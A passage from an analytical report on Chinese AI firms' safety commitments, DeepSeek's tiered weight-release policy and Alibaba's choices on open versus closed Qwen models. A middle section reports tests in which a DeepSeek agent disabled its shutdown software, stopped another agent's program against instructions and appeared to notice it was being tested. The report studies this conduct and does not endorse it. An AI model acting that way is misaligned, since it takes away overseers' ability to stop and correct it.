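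He also asked a model from each of the three firms to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones.

These answers are good evidence of political control over Chinese chatbots, but weaker evidence of what the companies meant when they signed. The AIIA text doesn't mention socialist values. When CAICT later asked signatories how they were carrying out the commitments, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both deal with severe risks.

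Colville's argument does expose a practical problem. The commitments don't define safety, so a company could red-team its model only for political content and truthfully report that it had tested the model. The AIIA and CAICT's own work also leaned towards content. Their AI Safety Benchmark began in April 2024 with content security, data security and ethics, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), although it included some questions on dangerous chemicals and hostility to humanity.

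### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT followed up quickly, which suggests the pledge was not purely symbolic. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate models. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk.

The results appeared in July on a website that CAICT and the AIIA had set up. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six commitments, including team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. Four of the 22 signatories evidently disclosed nothing, and CAICT didn't name them.

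Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic". The site briefly summarized common practices and gave little detail on what any one company did. CAICT's account doesn't break down the 43 practices by company either, so there is no clear public record of what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu each reported. A summary listing red-teaming as a common practice can't show whether Zhipu had tested GLM-4.5, which it released that month, for hacking ability, or what it would have done after a bad result.

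According to CAICT's 2026 report, Alibaba also has an internal body for AI safety governance and manages risks throughout a product's life, with compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. The report doesn't present these details as part of the July disclosures, and it contains no comparable description of DeepSeek or Zhipu.

CAICT uses Alibaba as its example of how a company sets red lines and bottom lines. For frontier risks, the report cites OpenAI's framework, which ties deployment to a model's level of risk in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. CAICT had collected 43 practices from Chinese companies by then, so its choice of an American example suggests that none of them was a comparable framework, though it may have just picked the best-known one.

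The generic summaries also waste CAICT's position as an intermediary between the companies. A list of practices common to the industry gives DeepSeek no assurance about what Alibaba does. CAICT may know more than it has published, but there is no sign that it shares those details with a company's rivals.

CAICT has not reported verifying any of the disclosures. In January 2026 it said the industry could take up testing in future, partly to check that companies' disclosures were true. It also complained that China had no agreed safety benchmark, which made results from different testers hard to compare. CAICT's own benchmark had grown to more than a million test items by then, and a 2025 revision added frontier risks, but the commitments don't require signatories to submit their models for testing.

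CAICT warns in its report that open models make misuse easier and that simple safeguards on the developer's side are hard to apply to them. The report doesn't explain how a developer should decide whether to publish weights. In July 2025, CAICT launched a separate safety initiative for open-source models with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

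### Whether there was a second round

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions released an updated text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks, hosted the session. The update keeps the first five commitments, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation.

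The new sixth commitment is the first to address misuse directly. Companies are to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the text does not define these risks. At the same session, Yu had warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the text mentions none of these dangers. The rewrite also removed the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the closest the December text came to mentioning loss of human control over AI.

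Elmgren and colleagues treated the July text as a second round of commitments and wrote that some key companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were conspicuously absent from it. If that were right, the best-known Chinese developer would have declined to renew its commitments just as they began to cover misuse.

A reader commented beneath the article that it was "highly misleading". The reader wrote that the July text was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

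The comment is probably right about the signatures. The opening of the July text names CnAISDA's members as the ones making the pledge, and they are research institutions, not AI companies. CAICT's statement on the launch lists no company signatures. CAICT promises there to work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice, which most naturally means the companies that signed the December text. CAICT's 2026 report gives a figure of 22 signatories for the December commitments but no figure for the July framework.

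Five new companies joined the original 17 on the website in the same month, which may explain the confusion. There is no evidence that DeepSeek stayed away from a new signing, so its absence doesn't show that it had withdrawn or lost interest.

The comment is less convincing when it calls the July text a work plan. The text consists of seven commitments in the same form as the original six, with no tasks, dates or assigned responsibilities. On DeepSeek's disclosure, the comment includes only a link to the AIIA website, where the summaries were too general to show what DeepSeek had done.

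More importantly, the July changes may not apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. If nobody signed the new text, the three companies are still bound only by the December version, which has no clause on misuse in high-risk situations. CAICT may regard the update as covering everyone who had already signed, but it hasn't published anything showing that the companies agreed.

### What would count as a breach

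A signatory to the December commitments would break Commitment I if it had no safety team, and Commitment II if it released a model without red-teaming it, but outsiders would struggle to detect either breach. A breach of Commitment V would be more visible, for instance if a company published weights with no information about the model's limits or risks. The standard is still low, because a company can disclose risks through a service agreement, where a general warning might be enough.

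Zhipu's release of GLM-5.2 without safety results shows how hard it is to establish a breach. The AIIA commitments require companies to test their models but not to publish the scores, and they don't mention cyberattack ability. Zhipu may have met every commitment without telling the public anything about the model's cyberattack ability, its most worrying skill.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using a detailed rubric and only public information from the companies. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. A similar study of the AIIA signatories would have little to score, since the July summaries don't show which company did what.

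The hardest case is a company that does everything the commitments require and still publishes a dangerous model. Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model and finds that it can guide an amateur through shutting down a hospital's network. DeepSeek trains the model to refuse such requests, describes the risk in the documentation and uploads the weights, but within days someone retrains it to comply.

The commitments provide no standard for deciding whether refusals were an "appropriate" safety measure for an open model. A critic could reasonably argue under Commitment I that they were not, because DeepSeek knew that users could remove them. DeepSeek could reply that it had tested the model, taken a recognised precaution and warned the public. The commitments also contain no procedure for complaints or for removing a company from the list.

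DeepSeek had made no promise like Seoul's commitment IV, so in December 2026, when it published conditions for withholding model weights, it went beyond anything it had agreed with its Chinese rivals.

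## DeepSeek's safety testing and its December 2026 release conditions

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments on 24 December 2024, promising to red-team its models before release and to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. Less than a month later, it published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous. Over the next two years it kept publishing weights and disclosed very little about severe risks. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that forbids it to release the weights of some of its future models.

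### Safety results eight months after R1

The technical paper that came with R1 in January 2025 reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no tests for severe risks. Safety results followed in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. According to Parameter's *DeepSeek flags safety bypass risks in open AI models*, R1 and V3 scored slightly above average on safety in a comparison with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's researchers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Every model, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, gave more harmful answers when jailbroken, and the open models were the most vulnerable. The researchers judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk management.

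Anyone who downloads R1 runs it without the additional layers, which stay on DeepSeek's servers. The warning was honest and useful, but it came eight months after the weights were released. The results also measure how often a model gives harmful answers, which is a poor guide to severe risk. A model might answer every question about hacking and still be too weak to help anyone break into a hospital's network.

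DeepSeek may have privately tested its models for severe risks. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in the same month that the company had done so internally, citing one person familiar with the matter. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, add that the scope and timing were unknown. They say the evaluation concerned threats to public safety and social stability, which could include political content as well as cyberattacks. They also attribute Chinese companies' silence about such tests partly to Beijing's caution. If the source was right, DeepSeek did more testing than its public record suggests, but secret tests give Alibaba and Zhipu no reason to hold back their own models.

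Chinese officials were already uneasy about open releases. That month, the standards committee TC260 warned that publishing a model's weights spreads its flaws, makes them harder to fix and makes it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", tech360.tv reported.

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026, according to Nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, which took the dates from the company's transparency page. DeepSeek reported no severe-risk tests for V3.2 and does not appear to have published any for V4. Outsiders' knowledge of V4's cyberattack ability comes from testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

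In a 2025 document on how its models work, DeepSeek said it wanted to protect users' right to know and reduce the risks of improper use. But its disclosures tended to be general. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero on how it acquires training data, although DeepSeek had named web pages, e-books and licensed collections among its sources.

### Fangcun AI's tests of V4.1 Flash

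In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 model. The evaluations tested for loss of human control, one of the risks that later appeared in DeepSeek's policy. According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the model controlled an AI agent, and the testers looked at whether the agent would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

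When Fangcun warned the agent that it was about to be shut down, the agent disabled the software that would have shut it down in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long-running task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

The two shutdown figures suggest that the model mostly obeys a clear order but doesn't infer from a warning that it should let the shutdown happen. Fangcun's researchers attribute this to a drive to finish the job. An operator who knows about the problem can reduce it by adding one sentence to the instructions. Even 2% would be a serious failure rate for an agent with access to important systems.

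V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the findings reflected problems common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek.

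Fangcun was largely independent of DeepSeek. It received no funding, free computing or special access from the company, and used the same paid interface as any customer. The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version only on 17 October, so the earlier tests were presumably of older models, for comparison.

The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun also tested the online service rather than an altered copy of the weights. Its results therefore provide little evidence about what a hostile user could do, and none about whether V4.1 Flash could help with a biological attack.

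Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, argues that training alone cannot keep agents safe and that operators also need monitoring and protection while a model runs. DeepSeek cannot supply those safeguards with a downloaded model.

### The policy of December 2026

The document's Chinese title means "Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". DeepSeek describes it as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company has therefore made no promise to rivals or a regulator and can presumably change the rules by itself.

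DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers four risks: cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale, for example through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The business journalist 刘 (2026) gives the fullest account of the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

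DeepSeek judges each risk separately. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would therefore face the stricter rules for cyberattack, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. This is sensible for open weights, because a developer cannot publish a model's weights while withholding its ability to hack.

The company also assesses open-weight releases separately from its website and API, the interface that customers' software uses to access its models. It must test any model intended for download in all four areas without the safeguards that DeepSeek runs on its servers, which corrects the main weakness of testing only an online service.

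According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), the tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. DeepSeek reasons that a model able to deceive people is less dangerous if it is not inclined to. That is reasonable for an agent acting on its own, but much less reassuring when a criminal holds the weights, because further training can change a model's inclinations. None of the published accounts mentions a test in which DeepSeek trains the refusals out of a model.

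DeepSeek then assigns the model to a tier in each risk area by comparing it with other developers' models.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets approval from its ethics committee |
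| L3 | Equal to or above the world frontier | The committee approves, and the analysis shows an internally documented safety margin below the red line |

A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek refuses to accept. If it decided, for example, that no model may enable an amateur to shut down a hospital's network, it would estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and compare it with that line. At L3, amateurs in its tests must fail by a wide enough margin to allow for errors in the tests and for improvements that other people might make to the model.

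The published accounts do not give DeepSeek's red lines or the size of the margin. Actualno quotes the company as saying it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether the same test results showed a sufficient margin.

### A prohibition with one exception

Press accounts disagree about how firm the L3 rule is. TechNode writes that the weights "cannot be published" without evidence of a margin. Actualno, in Bulgarian, quotes DeepSeek as saying it "may" stop such a release, which would leave the company free to proceed. The Bulgarian wording is probably a mistranslation of the English "may not", which can mean "is forbidden to" or "might not".

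"May not" is correct only in the sense of "is not allowed to". 凤凰网 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* both use 不得, a standard term of prohibition in Chinese rules that means "must not". 凤凰网's short description of the article qualifies the ban with "in principle", but its full account doesn't.

The rule that DeepSeek "must not" publish is still one the company set for itself. It has one exception, the documented margin, and DeepSeek decides whether a model qualifies.

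If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. It could also offer an L3 model online while withholding the weights, since it assesses online access and weight releases separately. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the company still supports open weights for their benefits to research, innovation and defence.

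### An invented model passes through the tiers

In a hypothetical example, the strongest open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on a cyberattack test and the strongest closed model scores 80. DeepSeek is training a new model and tests it three times.

| Version | Invented score | Tier | Consequence |
|---|---:|---|---|
| March | 55 | L1 | DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual assessment |
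| May | 68 | L2 | DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and committee approval |
| July | 82 | L3 | DeepSeek must keep the weights unless it documents a safety margin |

In July the committee finds no adequate margin. DeepSeek returns to the less capable May version and starts the red-line analysis that L2 requires. Before DeepSeek finishes the analysis, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75.

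The strongest open-weight model now scores 75, so the May version, at 68, drops from L2 to L1 even though its hacking ability is unchanged. DeepSeek could now publish it after the usual assessment, without a red-line analysis or committee approval for cyber risk. DeepSeek would still need approval if the model were at L2 or above for another risk.

The rules can also become less strict when a company launches a new closed model. If an American company launched one that scored 90, the July version, which scored 82, would move from L3 to L2.

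Real releases in the summer of 2026 would have had a similar effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, on 16 July, according to The Wire China. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, about six weeks later. If these were the strongest open models on that test at the time, a DeepSeek model scoring 40% would have fallen from L2 to L1 when GLM-5.3 was released.

DeepSeek has a reasonable argument for this. Once criminals can download a better hacking model from a rival, they would choose that one, so DeepSeek protects few people by withholding a weaker model. DeepSeek would also lose users, and researchers would lose a useful tool.

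But two models with the same score can differ in how many people can run them. If one needs a rack of expensive computers and the other a single machine, publishing the smaller model would still give many more attackers access. A rival's release may also have been a mistake. If Zhipu published a model that enabled an amateur to shut down a hospital's network, DeepSeek could put a slightly weaker model in L1, even if that model also crossed DeepSeek's own red line.

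Under DeepSeek's policy, the least cautious rival raises the level of ability that DeepSeek can release without special approval. If several developers adopted similar rules, each release could relax the conditions for the next. An agreement between the companies would work in the opposite way, with DeepSeek holding back because Zhipu and Alibaba had promised to do the same.

### How often the top tier would apply

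The L3 rule may rarely apply to cyberattacks, because a model that trails the frontier in that area cannot reach L3. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that V4-Pro was still four to seven months behind, so it would have been in L1 or L2 had the policy been in force.

However, the midpoint of the institute's estimates had fallen from 8 months to 5.5 in roughly a year. At that rate it would reach zero in the second half of 2028, though two estimates are far too few for a forecast. A single model with unusual training could also catch up much sooner, as GLM-5.3's unexpected jump in hacking ability suggests.

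GLM-5.3's level under DeepSeek's rules would also have depended on the test. If Mythos 5 set the frontier, GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 on CyberGym, where it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 according to Zhipu's figures, and in L2 on ExploitBench, where it scored far lower. The published accounts do not name the tests DeepSeek will use or explain how it will combine conflicting results.

DeepSeek may also find the world frontier hard to measure. It can download the strongest open-weight model and test it directly, but American restrictions prevent it from accessing some of the strongest closed models. It could rely on their developers' published scores, which may come from a different test set-up, or use the best model it can access, which would lower the threshold for L3 and make the policy stricter.

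An open model that trails the closed frontier by several months can still be dangerous. For example, a closed model might be able to guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital, and an open model might reach the same ability six months later, when the closed frontier has moved on. DeepSeek's policy would place that open model in L2 at most, although it would endanger the hospital as much as an L3 model would. For cyberattack, the red-line analysis at L2 is therefore likely to matter more than the ban at L3. The UK estimate covers only cyber ability, and an open model could reach the frontier sooner in another area, such as persuasion.

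### Why DeepSeek published the policy

DeepSeek says it based its red lines on expert judgement and international discussion. No published account reports that the policy cites the AIIA commitments, a Chinese regulation or EU law. Readers have to infer the company's reasons for publishing the policy from its text and timing.

The AIIA commitments are the weakest explanation for the policy. The policy is consistent with them, but DeepSeek released R1, V3.2 and V4 under the same commitments without publishing a severe-risk test for any of them. The commitments also don't mention chemical weapons or harmful manipulation. They may have led DeepSeek to set up a safety team that later wrote the policy, but there is no public evidence of this.

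Pressure from the Chinese state explains the timing better. In his July 2026 speech, President Xi encouraged open source but also called for stronger risk awareness and "security and controllability", as Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* points out. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and AI's role in biological risks. The third version of TC260's safety framework came out the same month. Actualno reports that it contained the first official warning that the most capable models could bypass safeguards and resist shutdown.

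Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in attitude but gives no evidence that officials asked for the policy. Similar warnings had not had this effect before. TC260 warned about open models in September 2025, and DeepSeek released V3.2 less than three months later without publishing any severe-risk results.

The policy does resemble a Chinese rule in its requirements for DeepSeek's ethics committee, which must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, also require at least seven members and a chair with one or more deputies. This may explain the committee's form, but the measures don't specify when a company should withhold weights.

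The policy's language most closely matches European law. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, including open-weight ones. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. It lists four categories of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepSeek's policy uses the same four categories but omits radiological and nuclear threats.

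The similarity extends beyond the list to the wording. The code defines loss of control in almost the same words that 刘 uses to describe DeepSeek's version. DeepSeek and the AI Act also both use the term "systemic risk". The Act connects it with a model's "high-impact capabilities", and DeepSeek, according to IT之家, connects it with "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The people who drafted the policy had very likely read the European texts or something based on them.

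However, they could have found similar ideas in China. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, and several ways people might lose control of AI. Like DeepSeek, it grouped biological and chemical risks without radiological or nuclear ones. The assessment used a risk framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. 数码风物志 (2026) claims in *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of that framework, but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so the claim needs confirmation.

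Even if DeepSeek borrowed from the European code, that doesn't prove it published the policy to comply with European law. The timing is consistent with that motive, since the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. But no published account mentions contact between DeepSeek and the Commission, and a company can copy a useful list of risks without being subject to the law behind it.

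Other developers' decisions may also have influenced DeepSeek. Alibaba and Tencent had already reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. 刘 notes that two weeks before DeepSeek's policy appeared, OpenAI had described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek would have looked unusually careless without a public policy by then. The evidence suggests that DeepSeek took much of the policy's language from international work on AI safety and published the policy when Beijing and competing developers were paying more attention to severe risks.

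### Who decides and who can check

DeepSeek's AI Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights at L2 or L3. According to 刘, its members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts when necessary. This range is useful because a safety specialist can object before the product team announces a date. But all these teams work for DeepSeek, and Liang owns a controlling share of the company. The published accounts don't cover how the committee votes or whether he can overrule it.

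Outsiders can check part of DeepSeek's work after a release. A tester such as Fangcun or CAISI could download the new model, compare it with the previous strongest open-weight model and judge whether DeepSeek should have put it in L2. If the model were much better at hacking than DeepSeek had claimed, the finding would embarrass the company, but the weights would already be permanently public.

The documented safety margin is much harder to check because the record is internal, and DeepSeek has not promised to show it to a regulator, another developer or an independent tester. If DeepSeek published an L3 model, the public would have to trust that the committee had seen good evidence. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether DeepSeek had withheld such a model for safety reasons or to earn more from its online service.

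The policy is still a clear improvement on DeepSeek's earlier practice. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but it has now named the risks it considers severe and said when it will refuse to publish weights, which Zhipu is not known to have done.

DeepSeek's policy is too new to have visibly changed a release. The first good test of the policy will be a model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in one of the four areas. DeepSeek could publish the tests it ran without safeguards, the models it used for comparison and a summary of the committee's reasons, while leaving out anything that would give attackers instructions. A rival could then see what restraint DeepSeek had shown and decide whether to match it.

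## Alibaba's decision to keep its strongest Qwen models closed

DeepSeek has set out when it would withhold a model's weights. Alibaba is not known to have published such conditions, but it has withheld the weights of several of its strongest Qwen models, most recently Qwen4-Max in November 2026. It may have done so to earn more from its cloud business, to prevent misuse or to satisfy the government. The order of its releases helps distinguish between these explanations.

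### Which Qwen models people can download

In the table, "service only" means that customers can use the model through Alibaba's apps or its API but cannot download it.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Not known | Service only |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 series | Up to 235 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | Open weights |
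| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Service only |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 series | 27 billion to 397 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Not known | Service only |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Not known | Service only |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Open weights |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Not known | Service only |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Open weights, Alibaba's own licence |
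| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Service only |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

Accounts differ on when Alibaba first kept its best model closed. Webster, in Transpacifica, dates it to the spring of 2026. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, puts it in September 2025, when Qwen3-Max launched. But 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* points out that Alibaba was already selling a larger, closed "Max" model alongside its open ones in 2024.

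The confusion probably arises because Alibaba's strongest model was open for a few months in 2025. In April, Alibaba said that all its Qwen3 models were open source, as Fortune (2025) reported. An updated version of the largest one remained its top model until September, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet*. Qwen3-Max, a closed model, then replaced it.

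In the spring of 2026 Alibaba went further and closed models outside the Max line. Within three days it launched Qwen3.5-Omni (which also handles sound and images), Qwen3.6-Plus and an image generator, without releasing the weights for any of them. Jordamøn reports that the company promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes".

Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max, publishing its weights ten days after launching the model on 3 August 2026. It had never before released the weights of a Max model. The downloadable version was text-only and lacked the image input available to online customers, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

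Three months later Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, although it has the same number of parameters, so size alone cannot explain why people can download only the earlier model. On 4 December Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. A compressed copy runs on a single graphics card, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, which means far more people can run it than can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

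### What Alibaba says about safety

Some of Alibaba's earlier safety work dealt with harmful requests and answers. In September 2025 it introduced Qwen3Guard, a separate model that classifies prompts and replies by risk. McGuinness, in *Qwen Goes to the Max*, describes it as Alibaba's first safety guardrail model. People who download a Qwen model can run it without Qwen3Guard.

Alibaba disclosed little about the safety of Qwen3.8-Max when it released the weights. According to 华尔街见闻, the weights came with only brief material on the model's design, training, operation and licence. None of the accounts of the launch mentions a test for severe risks. The day after the release, Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3 for security checks.

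Alibaba said much more about Qwen4-Max. Singh (2026) reports in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that the company sorted training data by each task's purpose, keeping material on finding and repairing software flaws and removing material on attacks. It also trained the model to resist misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

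Alibaba's own experts reviewed the results and concluded that Qwen4-Max had become substantially better at cyber defence and safer against offensive use, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026). The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* reports that internal tests also found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* states this finding more precisely, as no evidence that the model could greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

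Removing attack material is a stronger measure than training a model to refuse, because it targets the model's abilities. But Alibaba deliberately kept the model's ability to find flaws, which attackers need as much as defenders do. Li Xiaojian of the safety company Fangcun told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

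Alibaba also added security checks to the model's training in programming so that it would write code with fewer vulnerabilities. This protects the software its customers build but does not limit what an attacker can ask for.

La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* reports that nobody outside the company had verified the safety results at launch. The published accounts don't name the dangerous-capability tests or say how much extra help to an attacker would have counted as "significant", so it's unclear whether Alibaba ran a demanding set of tests or a handful of easy ones.

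Outsiders could check Alibaba's commercial claims more easily. The company said the average task cost 62% less than with Qwen3.8-Max. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a 67% drop on its own set of tasks, according to ABC Color.

An outside laboratory could also buy access to Qwen4-Max and test how it answers dangerous requests, as Fangcun did with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. But a refusal might come from a filter on Alibaba's servers, even if the model was capable of attacks. To check whether the model lacks that capability, a tester would want to train a copy on attack tasks and measure how quickly it learned them. That requires the weights or special access from Alibaba, and no account reports that anyone received such access.

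### Income from the cloud business

Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because customers then can't run it themselves or buy it from a rival host. Before August 2026, developers who ran open Qwen models on Alibaba's cloud paid for the hosting, while those with their own data centres mostly paid nothing, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026).

The company needed the money. Jordamøn reports that it had set a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three. A few weeks before the spring closures, it had announced a 66% fall in quarterly net profit. Exame's *Alibaba lança terceiro modelo de IA proprietário em três dias* (2026) says Alibaba hoped Qwen3.6-Plus would raise its AI revenue and was considering paid subscriptions to keep users. In May, Liu wrote on Alibaba's news site, Alizila,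 that AI products were forecast to overtake ordinary computing as the cloud unit's largest source of revenue in about a year.

Alibaba treated its video generators the same way. It released versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its WAN model under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. From version 2.5 onwards, it offered WAN only as a paid service. A video generator can do harm, for instance by producing fake footage of real people, but it cannot help anyone break into a network. Because Alibaba closed both kinds of model at about the same time, a shared commercial motive is more likely than a fear of cyberattacks.

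Alibaba released its best model, Qwen3.8-Max, openly, even though keeping it closed might have earned more. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba was partly trying to disrupt the momentum of Kimi K3, a model from its rival Moonshot. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 and promised to open the weights, but for the time being people could use it only through Moonshot's own app and API.

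An explanation that covers both closing a model and opening it calls for caution, because it could be stretched to fit anything. The Qwen3.8-Max licence provides some independent support. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 required companies that sold access to the model and made more than $20 million a year to agree terms with Moonshot, which could take up to 30% of the revenue. Before releasing Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba was planning a similar charge, 凤凰网 reported, citing Reuters. Under the final licence, companies that sell the model as a service, or build coding assistants on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million a year. So Alibaba had found a way to earn money from other hosts even with the weights open.

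Alibaba's prices fit this explanation less well. Foreign customers paid $2 per million input tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). The closed Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 in Alibaba's Singapore-run service, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). Alibaba has therefore not used its position as the only seller to charge more per token. It may want to build up usage first, or competition may be keeping its prices down.

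### Safety as a reason for the closures

Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 but released the weights of the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max eleven months later. If it closed models because they were dangerous, it should have become stricter as they improved. A safety rule could still produce that order if tests had shown the older model to be more dangerous in some particular way, but Alibaba has published no such results.

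In February 2026, Alibaba released the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which it described as comparable in performance to Qwen3-Max, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*. Delaying open releases makes business sense because customers who want the latest model pay for it while everyone else waits. As a safeguard, keeping Qwen3-Max closed would have delayed open access to similar abilities by five months at most.

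Safety is a more plausible reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed, because Alibaba at least described some precautions. But Alibaba also removed the model's attack training and found no significant dangerous ability, which weakens the safety case for withholding the weights. Further training might restore the attack skills, as Zhipu's unexpected results with GLM-5.3 suggest. That would be a good reason for caution, but none of the accounts of the launch reports that Alibaba gave it.

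They also do not quote Alibaba as saying that it kept the weights closed for safety. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* describes the arrangement in commercial terms, as a way to keep control of the flagship model while maintaining an open platform with smaller ones. The precautions may be sincere but unrelated to the decision to withhold the weights.

### Pressure from Beijing

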